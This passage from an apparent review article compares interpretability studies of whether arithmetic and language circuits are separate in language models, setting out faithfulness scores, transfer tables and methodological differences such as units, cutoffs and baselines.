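In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) designed tasks to separate an ability from the wording used to test it. Models calculated the same sums in digits and in words, spelled out the sums without calculating them, and identified which part of a sum comes first. Four language tasks covered verb agreement, pronouns, categories and sentence structure. The study used five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and each circuit contained the top 2.5 per cent of connections between a model's components.

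In Qwen3 8B, arithmetic circuits worked about equally well on sums written in digits and sums written in words. On sums in words, the circuit for digits had a faithfulness of 0.53, compared with 0.57 for the circuit for words. On sums in digits, the circuit for words had a faithfulness of 0.61, compared with 0.60 for the circuit for digits. These circuits were therefore not specific to the form of the answer, though the experiment can't rule out that individual neurons are.

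Kisako and colleagues concluded that the circuits for language and arithmetic are largely dissociated. Their transfer scores support this in one direction only. The table averages the scores for two arithmetic tasks (sums in digits and in words) and three language tasks (verb agreement, pronouns and categories), leaving out each circuit's score on its own task:

| Model | Arithmetic circuits on arithmetic | Arithmetic circuits on language | Language circuits on language | Language circuits on arithmetic |
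|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.31 | −0.05 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

Arithmetic circuits worked on arithmetic and largely failed on language. But in every model except Llama, language circuits did about as well on arithmetic as on other language tasks. In Qwen3 8B, for example, the circuit for categories scored 0.29 on sums written in digits, but 0.07 on verb agreement and 0.08 on pronouns. These results don't suggest a language system separate from arithmetic.

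One possible reason is that any circuit of this size includes general-purpose connections that help with sums. Something like this seems to happen when the task is to find the first part of a sum. In Qwen3 8B, that task's own circuit scored 0.57, while eight of the nine other circuits scored between 0.30 and 0.47, whatever their subject. Testing random circuits of the same size would show how much of the transfer is generic, but Kisako and colleagues didn't do this. They also didn't build two circuits for one task.

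In Qwen3 8B, the broad division between arithmetic and language remained when the researchers doubled the number of connections in the circuits, and when they used the smallest circuits that recovered 85 per cent of performance. The smallest circuits for spelling out sums were worse at calculating them than the original circuits were, so some of the original transfer probably came from connections that the spelling tasks didn't need. The groups of circuits that behaved alike were moderately similar across models. When the researchers divided the tasks into two to six clusters, the average adjusted Rand index between models ranged from 0.45 to 0.63.

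### Why the studies reach different answers

The three larger studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Han and colleagues | Hanna and colleagues | Kisako and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 123 billion parameters | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| Main unit | MLP neurons | Connections between components | Connections between components |
| Main cutoff | Top 0.1% | 85% of performance | Top 2.5% |
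| Baseline for overlap | Shuffled domain labels | Random circuits (formula) | None |
| Two lists for one task | No | No | No |
| Ablation of the selected units | Yes | No | No |
| Circuits run on other tasks | No | Yes | Yes |

The choice of unit can explain much of the disagreement. Two tasks can share every MLP block and still depend on different neurons inside them. This fits Li and Subramani's finding that tasks share component circuits but have task-specific neuron circuits. It also means that the core of MLP blocks Hanna and colleagues found in every circuit is compatible with the specialised neurons Han and colleagues found.

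Hanna and colleagues also ran a version of their analysis on what they called neurons, and still found no greater overlap among the form tasks. Their "neurons" were the individual numbers in each component's output. In an MLP block, each of those numbers combines contributions from all the hidden neurons, so the result doesn't rule out a separation among the hidden neurons.

The cutoff also matters, because a circuit that has to do most of a task must include weaker units as well as strong ones, and tasks from different domains tended to share the weaker neurons. The calculation that gave an upper limit on R gives roughly 0.75 when applied to the median overlaps between form and use. This is close to the 0.69 for the top 5 per cent of neurons in the larger models, but the units differ, so the match could be a coincidence.

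Differences between the tasks explain some of the remaining gap. The use tasks included recalling capitals, comparing years and tracking objects. If models have several kinds of specialised neurons, there is no reason to expect such a mixture to form one group. The results for the form tasks are harder to reconcile. Han and colleagues studied close equivalents of all five and found that language tasks shared ten times as much with one another as with other domains, while Hanna and colleagues found only a slight difference. Near-duplicate tasks and differences in unit, cutoff and model size could all contribute. Neither group ran both procedures on the same model and tasks, so we can't tell from their results which of these matters most.

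Shared components may also function differently in different tasks. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models facts about which of three points were connected, then asked different questions about the same facts. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B, they edited an early activation so that the model read a different fact, without changing the written question. The same attention heads then responded to different facts and affected later heads differently.

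To measure how much this mattered, the researchers estimated how a change in one head would affect a later head, both with and without the edit. Using the estimate for the current condition instead of the average of the two reduced prediction error by 53.6 per cent in Gemma but only 5.0 per cent in Qwen. Two circuits can therefore overlap heavily even when the model uses them differently, though the size of that difference varies considerably between models.
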